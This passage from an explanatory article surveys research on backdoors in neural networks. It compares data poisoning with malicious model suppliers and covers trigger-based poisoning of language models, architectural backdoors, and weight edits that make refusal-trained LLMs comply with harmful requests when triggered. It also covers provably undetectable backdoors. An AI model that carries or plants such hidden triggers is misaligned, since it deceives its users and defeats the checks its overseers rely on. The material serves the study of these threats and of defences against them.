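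At 0.1%, the attacker had to supply roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller, fixed numbers of documents, with a single run for each. The table shows the results for the rare string after all later training.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
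| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | – | – | 20.0% |

With the file path as trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes, although that number is enough for the gibberish behaviour. Some larger constant number might work, but the results in the table vary too much from run to run to tell. At 50,000 documents, the middle model is far more vulnerable than the smaller or larger one. Yet three other models of that middle size, trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged only 4.0%.

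The results at 0.1% do conflict with one part of the 2025 study, which found that model size made little difference to the gibberish attack. Here, all three sizes were trained on the same corpus with the same number of poisoned documents, but the success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. If the trend continues beyond 4 billion weights, large developers face a greater risk than a constant count of poisoned documents would suggest.

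Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after later training. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests and answers, left about 40% of the bias in their smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the 1.3-billion-weight model kept only 2.6 of its 19 points of bias. Clean examples of balanced answers may reduce a general bias but not a triggered behavior, because they rarely contain the trigger and so don't train the model to respond to it differently. This can't fully explain the results, because the imitated conversations in Hu and colleagues' experiment also had a trigger and left almost no backdoor in the finished agent. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model treats what it learns from prose as fact, which later training in conversation does not correct.

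## Why a model supplier has more control

A data supplier cannot set the network's weights directly. The contractor's employee can slip poisoned pictures into the camera firm's data, but the firm still trains the network with its own program. A model supplier delivers the finished weights, which the firm can only accept or reject.

The difference is easiest to see if we write down which weights each attacker can bring about. Suppose the firm buys a dataset D of N pictures, and the attacker can alter at most B of them. *Diversity Matters* (2026), which studies how a data supplier should choose the pictures to alter, writes this budget as B = ⌊rN⌋, the poisoning rate r times N, rounded down. With 50,000 pictures and a poisoning rate of 1%, B is 500. The data supplier can then bring about only the weights in the set

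W_data = { Train(D′, s) : D′ differs from D in at most B pictures }

Here Train is the firm's training program, with its architecture and settings, and s is the random seed. The attacker chooses D′ but has no say over Train or s. A hired trainer, by contrast, can deliver any weights in the set

W_model = { Θ : accuracy of F_Θ on V ≥ a* }

where V is the firm's held-out pictures and a* is again its accuracy threshold. This condition does not depend on how the trainer arrived at Θ.

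The firm would presumably apply the same accuracy test to a network it had trained itself, so every network in W_data that it would accept also belongs to W_model. A malicious trainer can produce these networks by altering B pictures and running an ordinary training program, so it can plant any backdoor that a data supplier can (the containment argument).

The trainer can also repeat the run with different seeds and deliver the best result. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) simulated this by training 50 networks for each attack. Among those with a clean accuracy of at least 75%, they kept the one whose accuracy fell by the largest factor when the trigger was present.

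### Weights that poisoned data cannot produce

Containment alone leaves open whether W_model holds anything useful that W_data lacks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out a condition for when an attacker can reach a given set of weights by poisoning. Training comes to rest where the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes as the weights change, averages zero over the training data. To make training rest at weights Θ, the poisoned examples have to cancel the gradient of the clean ones:

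(1 − λ) g_clean(Θ) + λ g_poison(Θ) = 0

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients over the clean and the poisoned examples, and λ is the share of poisoned examples in the mixture.

In logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes and one layer of weights w, each poisoned example can cancel only a limited amount of the clean examples' effect on training. Examples that w classifies wrongly push training towards smaller weights, and the push grows with the size of the error. Examples that w classifies correctly push towards larger weights, but this push is limited. It is small when w classifies the example correctly by a narrow margin, and small again when the margin is very wide, because the example then hardly affects the loss. It peaks in between, at about 0.28 in Lu and colleagues' units, whatever the example contains. If the clean examples push towards smaller weights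 with an average strength of c, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poisoned examples for every clean one. With c = 0.1, that is 36 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

Some kinds of model have no such threshold. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, any amount of poison can produce any weights if the attacker can submit arbitrarily extreme values. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues prove only that an attacker cannot produce given weights with less poison than the threshold, and even more poison than that may not be enough.

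They also compared poisoning the training data with changing the weights directly, using attacks meant to reduce a network's overall accuracy. Overwriting the weights of ResNet-18, a common image network, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.7 percentage points. When they instead designed poison to steer training towards those weights, poison equal to 3% of the clean data reduced accuracy by 13.7 points. A reduction of 20.0 points required 1.29 times as much poison as clean data.

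It is not clear how much this matters for backdoors. Weights that ruin a classifier fit the clean data badly, so training on that data moves the model strongly away from them. Backdoored weights fit the clean data well, so this effect may be close to zero and a little poison may be enough. That would be consistent with the 50 poisoned pictures in 600,000 that Chen and colleagues needed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) derives a similar minimum for attacks on the model's answer to one chosen input, which are somewhat closer to backdoors. These results show that some weights are available only to a model supplier, but experiments are needed to find out whether those weights include better backdoors.

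### Limits of the containment argument

This argument applies to the weights as delivered. If the firm then fine-tunes the network, its own training produces the weights it deploys, and the supplier controlled only the starting point. Backdoors vary considerably in how well they survive fine-tuning. If the firm discards the weights and trains again from scratch, a backdoor stored in them is gone. But poisoned pictures that stay in the firm's archive can plant the backdoor again in every new network the firm trains.

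A data supplier may even influence the model after the model supplier does. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, includes the case of a victim who takes a pretrained model from a site such as Hugging Face and fine-tunes it on a public dataset from an untrusted source. Even if the pretrained model is clean, fine-tuning it on that dataset may introduce a backdoor.

Imitating a data supplier also costs a model supplier money. When an attacker places 250 poisoned documents on the web, the developer pays for the pretraining. To produce the same weights, a model supplier would have to pretrain a large language model, which few attackers can afford. A malicious uploader is more likely to start from a model that someone else has already trained.

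Finally, a data supplier may reach developers who would never use a stranger's model. The large laboratories train their own, but they collect text from the public web and adopt datasets that improve their results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes data that contain a backdoor but also raise a model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to train on them. The data may be the benchmark's own training examples, a separate dataset advertised as helpful, or even the test questions, which can end up in training data directly or through examples generated from them.

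A model supplier has more control over each model it delivers, but a data supplier may influence more important models. The importance of the affected models could easily matter more to a company deciding how to spend its security budget.

### One attack under both threat models

Few experiments compare the two suppliers directly. Ma and colleagues ran the same attack under both threat models, using what they call a horizontal class backdoor. The trigger, a small white square, works on pictures of any class, but only if the picture also has a harmless feature chosen by the attacker, such as a smile. In their face-recognition test, the model identifies a smiling person with the white square as the attacker's chosen person, but still recognises an unsmiling person with the same square correctly.

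This backdoor may wrongly respond to the square without the smile, or to the smile without the square. The attacker therefore needs two kinds of poisoned pictures: smiling faces with the square and the wrong label, and unsmiling faces with the square and the correct label. Ma and colleagues call the second kind cover samples, which train the network not to respond to the square alone.

When the attacker supplied the data, they contributed equal numbers of both kinds, and the victim trained the model normally. Poisoned pictures made up 15% of the training data for faces and 12% for traffic signs. The harmless feature for traffic signs was rain.

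As model supplier, the attacker also changed the loss function. With ℓ(x, y) for the loss when the network should give picture x the label y, and T(x) and t as before for the triggered picture and the attacker's label, the whole loss is

L = L₁ + β·L_bd

L₁ = Σ ℓ(x, y) over all pictures without the square + α · Σ ℓ(T(x), y) over unsmiling faces

L_bd = Σ ℓ(T(x), t) over smiling faces

The first sum in L₁ is the ordinary training loss. It keeps clean accuracy high, and because it includes smiling faces without the square, it also keeps a smile alone from triggering the backdoor. The second sum penalises the network for misclassifying an unsmiling face that has the square. L_bd is small only if the network assigns the attacker's label to smiling faces with the square, so minimising it trains the backdoor.

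The factors α and β determine how much each part of the loss counts. Ma and colleagues settled on 0.3 and 0.2 by trial. A larger β made the attack succeed more often, but the backdoor also misfired more often because the network began to respond to the square or the feature alone. Training on the whole loss L from the start gave unstable results, so they trained the network on L₁ first and then fine-tuned it on L. A data supplier could not do any of this tuning on the victim's actual network.

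| Harmless feature | Supplier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | False activation: square without the feature | False activation: feature without the square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smile | Data | 95.4% | 92.6% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Smile | Model | 96.2% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Open mouth | Data | 96.1% | 93.8% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Open mouth | Model | 96.4% | 98.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
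| Eyeglasses | Data | 95.9% | 98.4% | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Eyeglasses | Model | 97.3% | 97.9% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Rain (traffic signs) | Data | 97.5% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Rain (traffic signs) | Model | 97.9% | 99.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The gain is largest for the smile. The attack success rate rises from 92.6% to 99.2%, and the square sets off the backdoor on 0.4% of unsmiling faces, down from 9.6%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden probably benefits more from the fall in false activations than from the higher success rate, because the attack already succeeded often.

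Ma and colleagues write that all four measures improved, but the attack success rate with eyeglasses fell from 98.4% to 97.9%. The face test set has only 777 pictures, so the drop is fewer than four pictures, and I wouldn't draw any conclusion from it.

Containment also holds in this case, because a model supplier who wanted the 98.4% result could have trained normally on the poisoned data and delivered the resulting network.

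### How much is due to the amount of poison

Ma and colleagues put no limit on the poisoning rate of the model supplier, who never has to show anyone the training data. Some of the improvement in the comparison could therefore come from more poisoned images rather than the new loss function.

The amount of poisoned data matters for a data supplier. When Ma and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate from 12% to 4% on traffic signs, with rain as the harmless feature, the attack success rate fell from 98.9% to about 92%, and both kinds of false activation stayed under 5%. At 1%, the attack succeeded only 72.4% of the time, and the square set off the backdoor on 21.5% of signs without rain. One percent of this training set is about 390 pictures, half of them cover samples. Chen and colleagues needed only 50 for a simpler backdoor in a much larger dataset, so a data supplier seems to need many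 more samples to plant a backdoor with two conditions.

An attacker who can poison only a small share of the training data can make up for it by adjusting the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 3%, Ma and colleagues made the trigger square partly transparent in the wrongly labelled pictures and left it opaque in the cover samples. When the attacker later used the opaque square, the attack success rate rose from 85.6% to 93.7%, with almost no change in false activations.

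With β = 0.2, the new loss function counts each smiling face with the square a fifth as much as an ordinary picture. A data supplier can achieve something similar by supplying fewer of these faces, since a picture that occurs twice in the training data counts twice in the sum. Much of the model supplier's advantage here may therefore have come from its freedom to use as many poisoned pictures as it liked, adjust the factors by trial and train in two steps.

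A medical experiment in the same paper is clearer evidence that a loss term can help by itself. The network diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and the harmless feature was that the patient was under 55, which is hard to see in a picture of skin. With the two-step training described above, the attack succeeded 75.9% of the time and misfired on 16.3% of triggered pictures of older patients. Ma and colleagues then gave the network a second output that predicted the age group, added a loss term for it and kept the other settings the same. The attack success rate rose to 90.8% and the misfire rate fell to 7.6%. The attacker controlled the training in both runs, so the improvement probably came from the added output and its loss term, and a data supplier cannot add an output to someone else's network.

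In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested how a higher poisoning rate affects a model supplier's attack on a language model. They note that studies of data suppliers usually use rates of 5% or less, while they tested rates from 5% to 100%. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model Llama-2-7b-chat to speak negatively about a topic such as OpenAI, and had another language model rate the negativity of its answers from 0 to 1. The unaltered model scored 0.13.

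The effect of raising the poisoning rate depended on the attack. With one method that spreads several trigger words across the prompt, the score for OpenAI rose from 0.12 at a poisoning rate of 5% to 0.37 at 100%. Another method scored 0.23 at every rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, with the topic itself as the trigger, scored about 0.15 at rates up to 50% and 0.58 at 100%. Attempts to make the model more positive about these topics had little effect at any poisoning rate, probably because its responses were already positive.

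At a poisoning rate of 100%, the fine-tuning data contains no clean examples, and Das and colleagues did not measure whether the model also became more negative about other topics. In *SilentCall*, the agents misbehaved without the trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Poisoning more of the data can therefore make a backdoor stronger but less selective, and Ma and colleagues' L₁ is partly meant to prevent this.

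The model supplier has both the unlimited budget and the choice of loss function, so the confound matters little when asking who has more control. It matters more to a defender who wants to know which of these two advantages to worry about, because the smile experiment cannot show that.

An attacker who trains the model can also add loss terms that no set of labelled pictures could add to the firm's own training program. One such term penalises every change that moves a weight away from its value in a clean model. Another penalises whatever a particular detector is designed to find.

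### Setting weights by hand

A model supplier can add a backdoor without any training by directly changing some of the weights in a finished network, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Many neurons in a trained network contribute little to its answers on ordinary pictures. An attacker can change the weights around these neurons so that they respond to the trigger and raise the score of the chosen class.

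Hong and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with four network architectures. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every network they altered, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most. The attacker needed no original training data, only 50 to 250 similar pictures to see how the neurons respond. On CIFAR-10, 50 pictures were enough for a 100% attack success rate, while ordinary poisoning needed at least 1,000 poisoned training pictures for a comparable result.

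The 50 pictures are used only to observe the network, while the 1,000 are used to train it, so the two numbers measure different things. Still, the results show that someone who has a copy of a popular model but not its data can plant a backdoor in it, within minutes for small networks and in about an hour for the largest one tested. An attacker who redistributes an altered copy of a well-known model, as Gao and colleagues describe, can therefore do so with less work than retraining would take. For the larger networks, however, Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger to suit the network, so the attacker could not use just any pattern.

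Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that the handcrafted backdoor was weaker than one from poisoned data. They compared the two on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The trigger reduced the accuracy of the network trained on poisoned data from 81.2% to 10.1%, and that of the handcrafted network from 77.0% to 19.6%. So editing weights by hand does not always produce a stronger backdoor. Hong and colleagues instead claim that it gives the attacker "more degrees of freedom", which the attacker can use for other aims, such as making the altered weights harder to detect.

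### Placing the backdoor in the architecture

The definition of W_model applies only when the firm has fixed the architecture. Someone who uploads a model usually chooses the architecture too, and can hide the backdoor there instead of in the weights.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a fixed component to an image network. If the original picture has a small checkerboard in the corner, the component adds very large values to a later layer, which overwhelm the normal computation. Otherwise it adds almost nothing. The component has no trainable weights, so further training cannot change it.

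The researchers tested this by playing both attacker and victim. The attacker trained a network on CIFAR-10 and published it. The victim kept the architecture, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. When the checkerboard trigger was present, the accuracy of the victim's network fell by a factor of about eight, to the level of guessing. In the examples shown, the network identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith. After retraining, networks that had carried a backdoor in their weights, whether from poisoned data or from editing by hand, reacted to the trigger no more than a clean network did.

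This persistence has drawbacks for the attacker. The attack somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy, and the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network would give, because the attacker knew neither the victim's classes nor the later weights. The component also needs a path from input to output that bypasses all trainable weights. Such a path is unusual, and a person reading the architecture can look for it. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automated search to design the architecture instead, the resulting backdoors were too weak to matter, and retraining removed them within a few passes through the data.

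The attack does not suit Gu and colleagues' setting, where the customer specifies the architecture. It is better suited to targeting people who copy a network's code from a public project, which is common. If they then train their own weights, they have not outsourced the model in the usual sense, and their situation is closer to what Gao and colleagues call code poisoning.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends the idea from image classifiers to models that process both pictures and text. The attacker tampers with the model before release and needs no access to the user's data, prompts or servers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, concludes that resetting the weights and retraining on clean data do not remove this kind of backdoor.

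### Editing part of a finished language model

The weights of many good language models are public, and an attacker can alter a small part of them and upload the result.

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, put a backdoor in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor makes a model comply when the request contains a trigger. The researchers calculated the change to the weights directly, without a training run, and allowed only changes that have almost no effect on how the model processes ordinary prompts. The attack still worked when they used as few as 16 example prompts for the calculation.

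The altered models kept at least 97% of their general ability, measured by their average score on three benchmarks relative to the original model. On a strictly graded set of harmful requests, the altered Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 53.5% when the trigger was present and 2.3% when it was not. Without the restriction on the change, it complied with 63.7% even with no trigger, and kept only 61.2% of its general ability. The restriction is therefore necessary for the change to produce a backdoor rather than just damage the model.

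Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on poisoned examples, a method available to both model suppliers and data suppliers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a compliance rate of 44.7% with the trigger and kept 81.2% of general ability. Editing did better on both measures. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning produced a higher compliance rate than editing (51.6% against 45.7%) but did more damage to general ability. A model supplier can try both methods and upload whichever result it prefers.

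Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, attacked a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights and was released in August 2026. Like some other recent models, it has a built-in memory. This consists of a large table of learned values, which the model looks up according to the words in the prompt, and a small set of weights that determine how these values enter the computation. They changed only this small set, which makes up 0.019% of the model's weights.

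On 115 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the altered model complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was not. The original model complied with 3.5% when given the trigger, so the trigger phrase does little by itself. All the requests contained wording designed to get around refusals, and the backdoor might work less well without it. On 100 ordinary factual questions, a backdoored version of the model answered 84% correctly and the original answered 87% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

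A success rate of about half is well below what attackers achieve with image classifiers. But a user can repeat a request, and success here means a usable answer to a harmful request, which is harder to produce than a wrong label. Fogel and colleagues got a higher success rate in a small model they built to study the mechanism. It had 14.2 million weights and the simple task of choosing one of five tools. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs and misfired on 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger, and clean accuracy was 99.6%.

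The loss function for the small model included terms that a data supplier cannot impose. One penalised any departure from the clean model's predictions on inputs without the trigger, and others penalised large changes to the memory's weights. The weights outside the memory stayed frozen. When Fogel and colleagues replaced the values retrieved from the altered memory with those from the clean model, the attack success rate fell to 0.15%, although the trigger was still in the input. The backdoor therefore depended on the memory.

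## Backdoors that are provably undetectable

An attacker can adjust a backdoor until a particular detector misses it, and a defender can then build a better detector. Cryptographers hold their own systems to a higher standard, which is that they should withstand every attack, known or unknown, that could be completed in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) applied that standard to backdoors and proved that a malicious trainer can sometimes meet it.

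"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier uses the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount to approve or refuse the loan. The bank tests it on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have refused. Snoogle can use a secret key to compute a different change for each application, unlike the yellow sticker in the stop sign attack, which was the same for every sign.

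### What the definition requires

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. One trains a classifier h_bd and outputs a secret key along with it. The other takes the key and any input x, and returns a slightly altered input x′ for which h_bd gives the opposite answer. (The classifiers here have only two answers, +1 and −1.) Let h_clean be a classifier from the honest training program, and let A be a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to have a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the quantity

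| Pr[A(h_clean) = 1] − Pr[A(h_bd) = 1] |

is negligible. This quantity is the test's advantage. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that guesses. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which works much like the length of a key. The advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power.

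The test receives only one of the two models. If the bank had an honest copy trained with the same random numbers, it could compare the weights. The definition also allows for a test that succeeds by trying every possible key, because such a test would take far too long to run.

The definition is harder to meet when the tester can see more of the model. In black-box inspection, the bank can submit any inputs and observe the answers. In white-box inspection, it has the complete description of the model, including the weights. Someone who uses a model through a web service is limited to black-box inspection, while someone who downloads it can do either. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the tester sees only average statistics such as accuracy, which is all the usual acceptance test provides.

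Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy. The same reasoning applies to robustness. Suppose a training method guarantees that no small change to an input flips the answer. A trainer with an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a classifier in which every input has a small change that flips its answer, and this classifier would pass any efficient robustness test about as often as the robust one. No efficient test could therefore certify the robustness of a model from an untrusted trainer.

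### A backdoor that checks for a signature

In a simplified form of the black-box construction, Snoogle divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. It adds a part to the network that counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks that the count is odd or even, whichever the group's secret bit requires. If all n groups pass, the network replaces its ordinary answer with the sign of one designated number, which the attacker can set.

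An input chosen without knowledge of the secret bits passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so tests on ordinary data will practically never set off the backdoor. Someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who reads the weights or collects enough triggered inputs can work out the secret bits.

A digital signature removes this weakness. A signature scheme has a private signing key, used to compute a signature σ for any message, and a public verification key, used to check that σ is valid for that message. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many others.

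Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as having three parts: a main part w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and n bits of space for a signature σ. The model with the backdoor is then

h_bd(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h_clean(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, Snoogle picks the bit y that stands for approval, signs (w, y) with its private key, and writes y and the signature σ into the application, for example in digits that hardly affect its meaning. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The verification part of the network accepts the signature and overrides the ordinary answer.

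The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the signing key is at least as hard as forging a signature, even for someone who can read all the weights, because the weights contain only the public verification key. A customer who has bought many cleaned profiles can't produce a new one either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Snoogle can add the mechanism to any finished classifier without its training data.

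The construction is undetectable only under black-box inspection. A bank that inspects the weights may see that the network contains a signature check, even though it can't activate the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check. They showed that some signature schemes fit into a network only four layers deep, which might make the check look more natural, but they could not prove that it would go unnoticed.

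Further training by the bank does not remove the backdoor if the part of the network that verifies signatures ends in a suitable threshold function. Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss. On an input without a valid signature, the verification part outputs zero, and the threshold keeps that output at exactly zero when the part's weights change slightly. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent adjusts only the rest of the network. The bank cannot produce the signed inputs that would make the gradient nonzero.

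Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any network that outputs 0 or 1 can be modified so that gradient descent never changes it. The modified network consists of three copies of the original side by side and a final layer that outputs the majority answer, which triples the network's size. Changing one weight in a copy affects only that copy, so the other two still determine the majority. Small changes to the final layer's weights don't affect the output either, because the majority comes out the same for a range of values. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight and every loss function.

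The proof does not cover a victim who changes many weights at once, for instance by adding noise or replacing whole layers. The tripled network would also look odd to anyone who tried to fine-tune it, because it would learn nothing.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

To withstand white-box inspection, the weights themselves must look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a training method from 2007 for a network with one hidden layer:

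h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of gᵢ and x. The honest program draws the entries of each gᵢ from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then fixes these values and trains only the weights wᵢ on the data.

The malicious trainer first chooses a secret key k, a vector with few non-zero entries. It then draws each gᵢ from a different distribution, under which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is almost exactly half an odd number, such as 1/2, −3/2 or 5/2. Everything else follows the prescribed program on the prescribed data. To flip the classifier's answer on x, the attacker adds k to it:

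cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + k⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, k⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The last step holds because 2π⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to an odd multiple of π, and shifting a cosine by that amount reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81, and adding ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ = 2.5 makes it −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier's answer flips whatever weights wᵢ training produced, as long as the sum was not too close to zero.

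Along the direction of k, the vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction can easily see the layers, but to anyone else the vectors look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud in many dimensions. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high-dimensional space), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The proof shows that any detector could be used to solve these problems. One could take vectors of unknown origin, train the weights wᵢ on top of them, and pass the finished network to the detector, whose output would reveal which distribution the vectors came from.

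Snoogle could still plant a backdoor if the bank supplied the data, prescribed the program and demanded a proof that Snoogle ran it faithfully, unless the bank also controlled the random numbers. The trainer has an advantage here because it can choose the seed s, which a data supplier can't do.

This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The change that activates it is the same for every input, so a customer who has an application from before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key may also give less advantage than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without it can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor's own. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor would survive gradient descent on the whole network.

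The trainer does not need specialised software. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the attack using only two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their statistical tests detected no difference between models with and without the backdoor, either in the vectors gᵢ or in the models' answers. The experiment shows that the attack is practical to build, but it adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because that claim covers every efficient test and they ran only a few standard ones. They did not attempt to reproduce the lattice-based argument on which the claim depends.

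### Could a data supplier do the same?

Goldwasser and colleagues remark that data poisoning attacks "likely fail to be undetectable". They base this judgement on earlier defences that look for statistical traces of poisoned examples in a network's internal activity, but they do not prove it.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker installs a rule V, which decides which inputs are triggers, by training a model on m examples labelled according to V. If the installation works, the training program has learned V from those examples. A defender who has m such examples can run the same program and reconstruct V by checking which inputs make the resulting model misbehave. A rule that no efficient program can learn would be safe from the defender, but the attacker couldn't install it by poisoning either, so ordinary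 poisoning cannot plant anything like the signature check.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem does not fully settle the earlier remark, because it is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an unsuspecting victim won't have. The theorem also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker computed using the secret, so it might not apply to a data supplier who crafts pictures instead of just labelling them.

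### A deep network with all its weights in view

The random-features construction covers networks with a single hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks in July 2026, for models that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, which training never changes. The matrix has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so it compresses n numbers into m.
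- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. They may stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The malicious trainer picks a secret vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1 at random. It then draws the rows of A from the Gaussian distribution on the condition that the product of each row with z is almost zero. For any input x,

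A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and these layers don't stretch distances much, so their outputs are almost the same too. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs a collision.

Their theorem compares the honest model with the one that contains the backdoor. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it gives

total variation distance ≤ √(m/n)

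backdoor strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

The total variation distance is the largest advantage any test could have, even with unlimited computing time. The strength is how many times closer together the trainer can bring two outputs than any efficient outsider can. The factor β measures how unevenly the later layers may stretch distances. A trainer can modify any efficient training program for such networks so that the finished weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones, but only the trainer can produce extremely close collisions.

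The strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m, but the bound on detection falls slowly:

| Compression ratio n/m | 2^(n/m) | √(m/n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.32 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 0.18 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.10 |

"Statistically undetectable" means that the best test has a small but nonzero advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple, nearly optimal test, which sums the squares of all the entries of A. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for the altered one, whose rows have almost no component along z. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the expected sum for an honest matrix is a million and the shortfall is 100, but chance alone moves the sum by about 1,400, so the test will rarely detect the backdoor from a single model.

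This backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, another input with nearly the same output, but the trainer can't choose what that output is. Snoogle therefore could not use it to turn a refusal into an approval. It could matter in a system that relies on different inputs having different outputs, and Bogdanov and colleagues mention false negatives and false positives in sensitive systems. They leave open whether stronger control is possible. They also suggest that a company could use the backdoor honestly to prove that it trained a model, by revealing z, which nobody else could have found.

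A network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, showed that the constraints still allow a useful model. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. A simple classifier on top of the embeddings was about 89% accurate. A deep network that sorts pictures into ten classes directly would usually break the second constraint, because it has to compress its input again near the end.

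The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the demonstration. The network's first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256, so 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and dividing by √(nm), about 450, leaves a guaranteed strength below 1. In separate experiments on a single layer with n = 100, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a vector z for which Az was hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best result of three search algorithms. This backdoor is far stronger than the theorem provides for these sizes, and the statistical guarantee does not hold for backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would probably still fail to detect them, but have not proved it.

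### Pretrained image classifiers

In most networks that people download, training has changed all the weights, so no layer of the original random numbers remains. Nobody knows the probability distribution of the trained weights, so it is unclear what it should mean for a backdoored model to look like an honest one.

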